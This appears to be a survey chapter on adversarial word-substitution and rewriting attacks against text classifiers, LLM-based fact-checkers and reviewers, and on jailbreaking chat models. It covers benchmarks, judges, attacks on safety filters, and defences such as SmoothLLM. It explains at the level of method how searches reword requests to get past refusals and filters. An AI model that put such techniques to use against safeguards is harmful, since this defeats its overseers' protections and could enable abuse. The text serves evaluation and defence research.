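In one example, a news story about a phishing scam mentions a "fraud squad chief", and the classifier labels it Sci/Tech with 97% confidence. An attack changes the phrase to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier relabels the story World with 54% confidence. After masking, the label returns to Sci/Tech with 96% confidence. Confidence in World therefore falls by at least 50 percentage points, and the detector flags the story.

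ELECTRA flags words that don't fit the context. In an unaltered text, these are often names or rare words that have little effect on the label. Masking the words that matter most to the classifier would be less reliable, because in an unaltered review those are words such as "wonderful", and masking them also changes the prediction.

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on BERT, using news stories, IMDB reviews and Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted. With the threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered texts by mistake, it caught 96% to 100% of the altered ones. A simpler detector, which looks for text to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability, caught 14% to 70%. RTD-Guard took 35 seconds to process 2,444 news stories, compared with 9 seconds for the classifier alone.

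A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for a service that receives few attacks. If 100 of 10,000 texts are altered, a detector that catches 98% of them flags 98 altered texts and 990 ordinary ones, so only about 9% of the texts it flags are altered. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

The test texts also came from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the classifier, and they report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could download the same ELECTRA model and add a constraint in TextAttack that rejects any replacement with a high score. The attacker could also keep replacing words after the label changes, until masking five of them no longer makes much difference.

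## 2021–2026: Word substitution against large language models used as classifiers

Developers trained each classifier in the previous sections for a single task, and the attacks could usually use its probability for every label. A large language model can instead classify text by following an instruction. For example, a user can send it a message with the question "Is this message spam? Answer yes or no" and read the label in the reply.

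### What changes with a prompted model

Many services return only the reply, so a score-based attack such as TextFooler has no scores to rank words by. Some services also return probabilities for the words of the reply, which an attack could use as scores.

A language model's replies can also vary between runs, because it usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. A borderline text may therefore get different labels, and an attack that tries many altered versions until one gets the wrong label will count some random errors as successes.

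Someone can alter the instruction given to the model as well as the text it classifies. A model that labels a review correctly under one instruction may mislabel it under another that means the same thing.

Finally, queries cost money. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens. TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries per IMDB review, and a 215-word review is about 300 tokens. At that price, the queries would cost around $1.70 per review, or $1,700 for a test on 1,000 reviews.

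### Searching with only the label

Hard-label attacks get around the missing scores by working backwards. They begin with a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label, then make it more like the original. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, do this in four steps:

1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms, and try again until the label is wrong.
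2. Work out how similar the text would be to the original if each changed word went back. Try these restorations in order, starting with the one that gives the most similar text, and keep the first that leaves the label wrong. Repeat until every remaining restoration would correct the label.
3. For each word that is still changed, look for a synonym that brings the text closer to the original while the label stays wrong.
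4. Return to step 2 until the query budget runs out, then output the most similar text found.

Suppose a model correctly labels "A dull film with a weak plot" negative, but labels it positive once random synonyms turn it into "A drab cinema with a frail conspiracy". The attack restores "film" and "weak" because the label stays positive without their synonyms. It keeps "drab" and "conspiracy" because restoring either original word would make the label negative again. The text is now "A drab film with a weak conspiracy". Step 3 might then replace "conspiracy" with "storyline".

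The synonyms are each word's 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, and the Universal Sentence Encoder computes the similarity score. The attacker can run both locally, so only the label checks use queries. If 20 words have been changed and one pass of step 2 restores all the original words, that pass takes between 20 and 210 queries.

Trying all 50 synonyms for every word in step 3 would use up the budget. The attack instead tests five at random and keeps the best one that leaves the label wrong, $\bar{w}$. It then draws five synonyms of $\bar{w}$ and combines them into a direction in the embedding space:

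$$u = \sum_{j} \frac{s_j - \bar{s}}{\sum_l |s_l - \bar{s}|}\,(v_j - v_{\bar{w}})$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th synonym, $s_j$ is the text's similarity to the original with that synonym in place, and $\bar{s}$ is the same similarity with $\bar{w}$ in place. The direction is weighted towards synonyms that raise the similarity and away from those that lower it. Among the candidates that still leave the label wrong, the attack picks the one closest to this direction.

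Liu and colleagues switched off parts of the attack to see what each contributed. The table gives the share of words changed in attacks on a convolutional network, with a limit of 1,000 queries.

| | MR | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms only | 39.2% | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Without restoring words (step 2) | 12.6% | 19.3% | 17.2% |
| Without refining synonyms (step 3) | 11.7% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
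| Full attack | 11.2% | 6.3% | 3.3% |

On long reviews, most of the improvement comes from putting the original words back.

The attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.0% on MR and 0.1% on IMDB, compared with 11.5% and 13.6% for TextFooler. It did better than TextFooler with less information because it sets no minimum similarity. Its success depends only on the random first step, so the quality of the final text matters more than the success rate. Ten volunteers correctly labelled 87.4% of the altered MR sentences and 88.6% of the altered IMDB reviews, in samples of 50 each. The figures for an earlier hard-label attack that uses a genetic algorithm were 82.6% and 84.4%.

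Liu and colleagues also attacked language services from Google and Alibaba with 350 queries per text. On MR sentences of at least 20 words, the attack changed 7.1% of the words for Google and 6.2% for Alibaba.

The method doesn't depend on how the target works, so it could run unchanged on a prompted language model. But if the model's replies vary, it may happen to give a wrong label when the attack restores a crucial word. The attack would then keep that word and continue from a text that the model normally labels correctly.

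### AdvGLUE: altered texts made once and reused

It takes less work to attack models the tester controls and then test every other model on the altered texts. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE test set this way from five of the GLUE tasks. For the word-level part, they ran TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, the particle swarm attack and a white-box attack of their own against BERT, its relative RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models voting together.

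They kept an altered text from these attacks only if it met three conditions:

- It fooled all three targets, including the two it was not made for.
- The attack had changed at most 15% of the words.
- At least four of five crowd workers agreed on its label, and that label matched the original.

Very few texts survived. The table shows the attack success rate before and after filtering, averaged over the three targets.

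| Attack | SST-2, before → after | MultiNLI, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4% → 9.0% | 61.5% → 1.6% |
| TextBugger | 88.1% → 8.9% | 69.4% → 8.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8% → 4.0% | 65.0% → 2.6% |
| Particle swarm | 89.1% → 8.3% | 78.5% → 3.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the attacks' outputs change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but the detailed breakdown doesn't support this. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts for failing to transfer or for changing too many words, and a text that fools only BERT can still be valid. Of the texts that reached the crowd workers, about 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Roughly 50% to 70% of the texts therefore failed human review, which is still a large share.

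About half of the 4,978 test examples come from word-level attacks, only 431 of them from TextFooler. The other half includes rearranged sentences, added distractions and examples that people wrote.

ELECTRA and DeBERTa, both relatives of BERT, were not used to build AdvGLUE, but they scored much lower on it than on ordinary GLUE. ELECTRA's average score fell from 93.2 to 41.7, and DeBERTa's fell from 92.7 to 60.9. On TextFooler's examples alone, ELECTRA scored 43.1 and DeBERTa scored 65.1.

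### Why a fixed set measures transfer

A model's score on AdvGLUE depends on whether it shares the weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa. In Jin and colleagues' tests, reviews altered to fool a convolutional network rarely fooled BERT, but TextFooler was very effective when it attacked BERT directly. Testing BERT only on the reviews that fooled the convolutional network would have made it look almost immune to word substitution.

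Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only texts that fooled all three of their target models, but those three are closely related models. A newer model may make few of the same mistakes but make others that an attack aimed at it would find. It may also have been trained on the published development set.

The selection can also make models look less robust than they are. Every word-level example in AdvGLUE has already fooled three models, so the set is much harder than a random sample of altered texts. ELECTRA's score of 41.7 therefore doesn't estimate how often an ordinary change of wording would mislead it.

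*DecodingTrust*, a 2023 evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, updated the method with a test set called AdvGLUE++. It attacked open chat models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, then tested the two GPT models on the altered texts. Chat models resemble GPT-4 more closely than BERT does, but the test still measures how well attacks on one model transfer to another.

### Attacks on the instruction

*PromptBench*, also from 2023, leaves the inputs alone and alters the instruction. An attack such as TextFooler might replace words in "Classify the review as positive or negative" and keep the changes that cause the most errors. One instruction serves a whole dataset, so the natural measure is the relative fall in accuracy:

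$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the altered instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the original instruction}}$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the relative drop is one third. An outsider usually can't edit the instruction a company has written, so a large drop is mainly a sign to the company that its own wording affects accuracy.

PromptBench also became a software library. Gidatkar and colleagues used it for their test of TextFooler on BERT and to attack RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a small model trained to follow instructions. TextFooler never succeeded against Flan-T5, and BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa. Gidatkar and colleagues describe this as remarkable resilience.

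The evidence for this is very thin. RoBERTa faced only seven attacks, and an attack that normally works a third of the time would fail all seven times in about 6% of such tests. RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack was 35% in one table and 20% in another, and Flan-T5's was also 35%. A model with low accuracy can have a 0% attack success rate simply because it gives the same answer to every input, including the altered ones.

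### TextFooler against automated reviewers

Lin and colleagues ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and three other attacks on language models that score scientific papers. The models gave each paper eight scores from 1 to 10, for qualities such as originality and clarity, and each attack tried to raise the total. The total can rise a little at a time, so it gives the search some of the feedback that a probability would.

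A whole paper has too many words to test, so Lin and colleagues first asked the model for a review and looked for passages of the paper that the review repeated. They attacked at most the 50 most important words in those passages, with up to 15 candidate replacements for each.

An attack counted as a success if the total rose by at least one point out of 80. These are the results for 523 papers:

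| Model | TextFooler, success | TextFooler, average rise | BERT-Attack, success | BERT-Attack, average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 3.77 | 87% | 3.59 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 4.71 | 89% | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85% | 2.98 | 71% | 2.36 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 91% | 3.94 | 90% | 4.17 |

Random variation could account for much of this. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, so the same paper may get a slightly different total each time. TextFooler used about 50 queries per paper and looked for the highest score. If an unaltered paper had a 5% chance per run of scoring at least a point above its first total, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 independent runs would be $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

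Lin and colleagues report that the rises were statistically significant, but a test that compares one ordinary score with the best of many would find a significant rise even if the edits did nothing. The attacks' similar success rates are another reason to doubt that the edits caused the rises. DeepWordBug changed less than 1% of the characters in the sentences it edited, while another attack rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible, yet their success rates against GPT-4o were 90% and 92%. Scoring the original paper 50 times and taking the highest total would show how much the edits add, as would scoring each altered paper again in fresh runs.

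### Rewriting the whole text

Other researchers ask a language model to rewrite the text instead of replacing words one at a time. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested two such attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, using only the labels these models returned. The inputs were spam, hateful or toxic comments and false news claims, and the goal was always to make the model label them harmless.

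In DyDec, the more elaborate attack, one model explains why the target assigned its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original. If the rewrite fails, the models try again with that feedback, for up to eight rounds. StaDec, the simpler attack, gives one model fixed instructions and feedback after each attempt on whether the rewrite fooled the target and was similar enough to the original. On GPT-4o, DyDec cost an average of $0.07 per text and StaDec $0.015.

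Sultana and colleagues compared both with PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase.

| Dataset | GPT-4o: DyDec | GPT-4o: StaDec | GPT-4o: PromptAttack | Llama: DyDec | Llama: StaDec | Llama: PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 1.0% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0.0% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 0.0% |
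| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| False news claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PromptAttack's failure suggests that unguided small edits rarely mislead these models. It doesn't show that synonym attacks in general fail, because PromptAttack doesn't choose its edits based on why the target model assigned its label. A hard-label search with synonyms would be a fairer comparison.

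Some of the successes behind the high rates for rewriting may be invalid. Sultana and colleagues read the rewritten texts and found that hateful and toxic comments had often become less aggressive. Spam had lost its links and phone numbers, though a spammer could put those back, and some of the false claims had become fictional scenarios. StaDec's spam rewrites for Llama were often short fragments of the original, which the Llama similarity checker still scored as very similar.

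Sultana and colleagues also tested DyDec's successful rewrites on classifiers that had played no part in the attack. The rewrites fooled these classifiers between 68% and 100% of the time, and the hate speech rewrites did so 100% of the time, whichever model had written them. Word substitutions that exploit one model's quirks usually transfer much less well. One explanation for the strong transfer is that many of the rewrites really were less hateful, which any competent classifier would detect.

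### Rewriting claims for fact-checkers

Bethany and colleagues attacked systems that look up evidence for a political claim and then classify it as true or false. An attack on such a system can succeed by disrupting the search for evidence or by causing an error in the model that compares the evidence with the claim. One GPT-4o agent rewrote each claim, and a second revised the first agent's instructions after every failure, with a budget of ten queries. The attack made true claims look false and false claims look true.

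Each rewrite had to pass two automatic similarity tests, a check by GPT-4o that the core claim was unchanged, and a grammar and readability check. The comparison attacks, including TextFooler, need probabilities that the fact-checkers don't return, so Bethany and colleagues ran the attacks on a RoBERTa classifier and sent the altered texts to the fact-checkers. The table gives attack success rates.

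| Fact-checker | TextFooler, via RoBERTa | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar, with live web search | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL, using Qwen2-VL-72B | 3.1% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact, using GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster, an older system | 23.9% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

ClaimBuster finds evidence by matching words, so it often finds nothing to compare a reworded claim with. Bethany and colleagues counted ClaimBuster's "not enough info" replies as errors, which helps explain the 97% figure.

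On the three modern systems, no word- or character-level attack succeeded more than 3.9% of the time. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only the rewriting attack could query the fact-checkers. They argue that most of the gap comes from rewriting, citing the version with fixed instructions. But that version also had ten attempts at the real target, so its results don't separate the effect of rewriting from that of direct access. The word-level attacks were also limited to ten queries. The claims average 103 characters, or roughly 17 words, so if the limit applied to the RoBERTa model, TextFooler would have run out of queries before it finished ranking the words.

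The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and harder to read, and they used more hedging words such as "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially". These words can change whether a claim is true. "The bill bans gas stoves" may be false while "The bill might restrict some gas stoves" is true. Bethany and colleagues had three people judge 200 pairs of texts to set the similarity thresholds. They left a human check of the attack's outputs to future work, so it is unclear how many of the successes were errors by the fact-checker.

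A defence that simplifies each claim before it reaches the fact-checker cut the attack's success rate from 30.4% to 10.6% on ICL, from 40.3% to 20.8% on Verifact and from 20.0% to 10.4% on Sonar. The simplifier's instructions include removing ambiguous qualifiers, so the defence may work partly by restoring the original claim.

### An attacker that learns from its target

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, went back to replacing individual tokens, but trained the attack on its target. The attacker is a BERT model that proposes replacements. During training, it changes tokens at random positions and receives a reward based on the target's response:

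$$r = \alpha \, r_{\text{adv}} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{sem}}$$

The reward combines the fall in the target's confidence in the correct label with the similarity between the original and altered texts. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward replacements more likely. Training requires the target's probabilities but not its gradients. To attack a new text, the method ranks tokens by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, and tries up to 40 learned replacements at each of the three most important positions.

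The new attack reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers to 2.0% on SNLI and below 1% on both halves of MultiNLI. It averaged 13 to 16 queries per text, not counting those used in training. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 4.0% on SNLI and 8.3% to 9.6% on MultiNLI, averaging 60 to 86 queries per text.

Training helped less than these comparisons suggest, since the same attack with an untrained BERT already cut accuracy to 5.7% on SNLI and to between 2.1% and 3.0% on MultiNLI. Much of the advantage over TextFooler probably comes from looser rules. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes similarity from the reward, and acknowledge that the attack doesn't explicitly check grammar. In one example, the attack replaces the full stop after "those people" with the letter "g", giving "those peopleg", and BERT's answer changes from entailment to neutral. A reader would ignore the misspelling,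 so the model's error is real, but the change isn't a synonym substitution. The reward doesn't rule out antonyms either.

The reported share of changed tokens on SNLI, 5.1%, also makes the changes look smaller than they are. Changing one word in an eight-word hypothesis changes 12.5% of it, so the 5.1% probably counts the premise too, which the attack did not change. TextFooler's 18.5% counts only the hypothesis.

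The named language models in these classification and scoring tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the tests don't show how easily a synonym can mislead a model released in 2026. Chen and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, but only for whether altered requests could get past its refusals.

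## 2023–2026: From wrong labels to failed refusals

Unlike a classifier, a chat model can fail by answering a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Testers can also use word substitution to look for this failure, by replacing some words in a refused request and checking whether the model now complies. The components that TextAttack defined for classifiers still apply, but most are harder to specify for chat models.

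| Part of the attack | Against a classifier | Against a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | A text that the model labels correctly | A harmful request that the model refuses |
| Goal function | The label is wrong | A judge decides that the reply complies |
| Transformation | Synonyms | Synonyms |
| Constraint | The text keeps its correct label | The request keeps its harmful intent |
| Search method | Usually guided by label probabilities | Often guided only by the text of the replies |

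### Judging a reply

A model can refuse a harmful request in many ways and comply in many more, so there is no single correct reply. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that it is hard to write an exhaustive list of phrases or criteria for identifying a jailbreak.

Some early studies searched each reply for a short list of stock refusal phrases and counted the reply as a jailbreak if it contained none. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared this rule with human labels on 300 exchanges, 100 of which were harmless but resembled harmful ones. The rule agreed with the labels 56.0% of the time and wrongly counted 64.2% of the non-jailbreak replies as jailbreaks.

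Models can also comply in part. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) spent several months writing criteria for such cases in *HarmBench*. They count an attack as successful if the reply gives a warning and then helps, but not if it only discusses the request or is vague or very short. Code with errors still counts, because they want to measure whether the model's safeguards held rather than how well it can program.

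Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, instead scored how much useful information a reply gives. They found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so earlier judges had greatly overstated how well the jailbreaks worked.

According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an attack's success can mean that the model did not explicitly refuse, that it made a substantive attempt, or that its reply fulfils the harmful purpose. If a model agrees to write a malicious program but the program doesn't work, the attack succeeds by the first two standards and fails by the third.

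### Keeping the request harmful

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock. An attack that ignores word senses might replace "pick" with "choose", and the model would then give advice on buying a lock. Because the new request is harmless, the model's compliance does not mean that a safeguard has failed.

This problem is probably worse for requests than for film reviews. A long negative review can still be negative with a dozen odd words in it, but the harm in a one-sentence request may depend on a single word. Chao and colleagues' benchmark has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a charity fraud plan is paired with a question about past cases.

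Their definition of a jailbreak deals with the problem by checking the reply. If $G$ is the original harmful request, the attacker looks for a prompt $P$ such that

$$\text{Judge}(\text{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{True}$$

The judge compares the reply with the original request $G$, even if the altered prompt asked for something else. If $G$ asks how to pick a lock and the reply gives advice on buying one, the attack fails. Mazeika and colleagues list earlier studies in which the judge was given the altered prompt and the reply but not the original request. Such a judge could count an answer to a different, milder request as a success.

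The formula doesn't require the model to have refused $G$ in the first place. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, include that condition. If $U$ is the set of unsafe replies, $x$ the original request and $x'$ the altered one, they require

$$f(x) \notin U \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \in U$$

However, this version doesn't require the unsafe reply to answer the original request. A sound test of a synonym attack needs that requirement as well as the refusal condition, which serves the same purpose as skipping texts that a classifier already gets wrong.

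Mazeika and colleagues point out another difference. Someone attacking a classifier looks for small changes that preserve meaning, whereas someone seeking harmful help from a chat model can write anything. Synonym substitution therefore covers only a small part of what the second person might try.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) traces jailbreaks to three weaknesses. A model may prioritize helpfulness over avoiding harm, its safety training may have missed a kind of request, or the training may have covered that kind with too few examples to make refusals robust. Synonym attacks probably test mainly for the third weakness, so a model that resists them may still comply when given a false but persuasive reason for the request.

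### Searching without scores

TextFooler relies on small changes in probability to tell which word swaps help. A chat model that returns only text may refuse a request in the same words before and after a swap, so the attacker can't tell whether the swap helped.

Hard-label search needs no scores, but it starts from a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label. Such a starting point is harder to find for refusals, because random synonym swaps that end a refusal may also remove the harmful request. In 2025, attacks such as MIST and LatentBreak applied synonym search to refusals.

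### Attacks that missed known solutions

When a search fails, the model may be robust or the search may be weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) designed a test to distinguish these cases. They first ran two existing white-box attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which can insert any tokens, not just synonyms. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens to try to make a model produce toxic words.

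ARCA was the stronger attack. Its best success rate was 84% on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but only 8% on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output. GBDA's best result on Vicuna was 1%. On these figures alone, Vicuna's safety training looks like a good defence.

Carlini and colleagues then built test cases that they knew had a solution:

1. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia that the model nearly always continues in the same way. For example, it almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama".
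2. They put many different short strings in front of the text, up to a million where there were too many to try them all, and recorded how the model continued. If the string contains an opening bracket, for instance, the model may close the bracket after "Barack" instead.
3. They made a very rare continuation the target and ran each attack over the same space of strings.

The test cases were constructed so that brute force solves all of them. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA solved 9.5%.

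This design shows that both attacks often miss solutions that exist, so their failure against Vicuna is poor evidence that Vicuna is robust. It doesn't show that Vicuna has weaknesses that the attacks missed. The test cases used only GPT-2, and the targets were harmless words. Each target also had a probability of only about one in a million as a continuation, so the pass rates don't estimate how often the attacks would miss a way to get toxic output.

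Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text attack could make a safety-trained model produce harmful output. Their other evidence came from image attacks, in which altered pictures made every model they tested produce toxic text in every trial. Within weeks, Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture by publishing a gradient-based search for a string of tokens that makes chat models comply when it follows a harmful request.

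The same check would be useful for synonym searches. A short text with four replaceable words and five synonyms for each has only 1,295 altered versions, so a tester could try them all and find out whether a failed search had missed a successful attack or none existed.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

By early 2024, researchers had many automated jailbreaks but no common way to compare them. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work. When the judge only searched for refusal phrases, the maximum length of the reply could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. Their benchmark, HarmBench, fixes the requests, the judge and the way the model generates its replies, as does JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues.

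| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510, of which 110 include an image | 100 |
| Harmless requests | None | 100 on matching topics |
| Main judge | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned for the task | Llama 3 70B, with written instructions |
| Length of reply | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Attack budget | Each attack has its own settings | No limit, but reports average queries and tokens |

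HarmBench and JailbreakBench both have rules meant to keep attacks from exploiting the judge. HarmBench sets aside 100 requests and a separate judge for developing attacks, and keeps the other 410 requests for the final test. JailbreakBench doesn't let submitted attacks use its judge.

The two benchmarks still measure different things. A model might refuse at first and start helping after 200 tokens, which a 150-token reply would not show. The benchmarks also use different judges. HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on its own validation set but only 78.3% of the time on JailbreakBench's 300 exchanges, partly because it flagged many harmless exchanges as harmful.

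Neither benchmark gives every attack the same budget. In JailbreakBench's results for Vicuna, suffix search succeeded on 80% of requests and used about 256,000 queries per request. Another attack succeeded on 89% with an average of two queries, but that count excludes the queries its developers used to prepare its template and starting point.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares eight methods on the same 50 requests and separately varies the number of attempts allowed. A method that keeps the best of several replies has more chances to succeed than one that generates a single reply, even if its wording is no better.

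Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and found that no attack worked on every model and no model resisted every attack. Results were similar for models of different sizes within a family but varied widely between families. An attack's success rate on one chat model is therefore weak evidence of its success rate on a model from another developer.

They also trained a model on suffix attacks that they kept updating during training. Suffix search then succeeded on 5.9% of requests against this model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. The training helped less against attacks that work differently, as had happened earlier with classifiers.

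Researchers still use both benchmarks in 2026, though often only parts of them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) uses HarmBench as one of two standard tests. *Enmo Safety* (2026) combines eight of JailbreakBench's harmful goals with five types of jailbreak for its final test. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) uses 596 human-labelled replies from HarmBench to check newer judges, and finds that different judges give very different success rates for the same replies.

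Dashtbani and Dmitrienko instead use StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, each in 20 altered forms. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger are based on success rates that measure different things.

Published rates also go out of date. JailbreakBench's original results cover Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all several generations old. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that many of its attacks are several years old and that the models in the original papers may have been easier to attack than newer ones. Its developers test different versions of each attack on separate prompts and keep those that work best. Their rules exclude any model that helped create or tune the attacks from the evaluation, but they did evaluate a small Qwen2.5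 model that they had also used to compare versions, and they warn that its result may be biased.

### Safety filters

Mazeika and colleagues describe filters as the most widely used defence in production. A filter is usually a separate model that classifies a request or a reply as safe or unsafe, so the original method applies directly. The attacker starts with a harmful text that the filter blocks and changes words to get it labelled "safe". Some filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, have public weights, so a tester could read their probabilities and run a score-based attack.

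To jailbreak a chat model behind a filter, a request must get past the filter, and the model must then understand it and comply. Heavier rewording may help a request get past the filter but is also more likely to change what it asks for. A success rate measured on the filter alone can therefore overstate the danger to the whole system. Sultana and colleagues' hate-speech rewrites had a similar problem, since many of the comments that got past the classifiers had become less aggressive.

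The filter's accuracy when it is not under attack also matters. In Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful replies, although the attacks that produced them targeted chat models, not the filter. Its successor, Llama Guard 2, missed 10.9%. An attack on the first version could be tested only on the roughly 39% of harmful replies it caught, so most harmful replies would go unblocked even if the attack rarely succeeded.

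Rewording can also affect filters and judges that read the model's replies. *D-Judge* (2026), a paper on a defence against jailbreaks, collected pairs of replies with the same meaning but different harm scores from a judge model. It used a language model to reword moderately harmful replies to raise or lower the score, and kept a pair only if an automatic check found that each version implied the other. That check can make mistakes, as the similarity filters in earlier attacks did. But if most of the pairs do match in meaning, a judge used to score synonym attacks may itself be sensitive to synonyms.

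Single words can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing words such as "kill", as in how to kill a Python program. Llama 3 8B refused 5% of the questions they tested, and 48% after safety training with a method called Deep Refusal.

Swapping synonyms in harmless questions is a simple way to test refusals. If a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a program but will explain how to "stop" one, its refusal depended on the word rather than the request. The tester only has to recognise a refusal, and doesn't need a harmful request or a way to judge whether an answer is harmful.

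### Rewording the prompt as a defence

A defender can alter the prompt too. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence that makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. Let $JB$ be 1 if a reply is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't. The defence then takes a vote:

$$V = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} JB(\text{LLM}(Q_j)) > \gamma, \quad \text{otherwise } V = 0$$

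Here $Q_j$ is the $j$-th altered copy and $\gamma$ is the threshold. The user receives one of the replies that agree with the vote. With ten copies and a threshold of one half, if three replies were jailbroken and seven were refusals, the user would see a refusal. SAFER uses a similar vote for classifiers but replaces words with synonyms.

*Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) explains that strings found by suffix search lose much of their effect when a few characters change. The model can usually still read the rest of the prompt, so an attack that relies on the prompt's meaning should lose less of its effect.

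Chao and colleagues tested this defence and a simpler one that replaces each word with a synonym 5% of the time. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna.

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Random synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 80% | 4% | 11% |
| Prompts written by another language model | 69% | 55% | 22% |
| A popular hand-written template | 90% | 73% | 17% |
| Template plus random search | 89% | 68% | 2% |

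SmoothLLM worked well only against suffix search. Replacing words with random synonyms cut every attack's success rate to 22% or less, which Chao and colleagues call surprisingly effective. Some of this drop may come from synonyms that change the request, so that the model answers a different question and the judge marks the reply safe. The results don't separate such replies from refusals.

Replacing words with random synonyms didn't always work as a defence. On GPT-4, the success rate of suffix search rose from 4% without the defence to 15% with it. This is one of 16 combinations of attack and model, so the rise may be partly chance, but some synonyms may also have made GPT-4 less likely to refuse. The tests also reused prompts made for undefended models, so an attack designed to beat the defence could succeed more often.

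A more careful defence, called semantic smoothing, paraphrases the whole prompt while keeping its meaning, then takes a vote in the same way. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests it against attacks that work through the meaning of a request rather than through odd strings. With the defence, the average attack success rate was 16.00%, 2.67 percentage points higher than without it. The rate rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite, while more resistant models stayed at or near zero.

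The paper's explanation is that a paraphrase that keeps a request's meaning also keeps its harmful intent. The paraphrase may even help the attacker by using wording the model has not learned to refuse. If so, whether the model refuses can depend on wording even when nobody is searching for words that avoid a refusal.

The number of votes was not the obstacle. The defence used seven paraphrases. If each had a probability $p$ of getting a safe reply, all seven would be safe with probability $p^7$. Setting that to 0.025, for a two-sided 95% confidence interval, gives a lower limit for $p$ of

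$$0.025^{1/7} \approx 0.59$$

This limit is above one half, so seven safe replies are enough to certify that most paraphrases would get a safe reply. One jailbroken reply among the seven lowers the limit to about 0.42, which is too low for a certificate. For the attacks that succeeded, the paraphrases could not produce seven safe replies.

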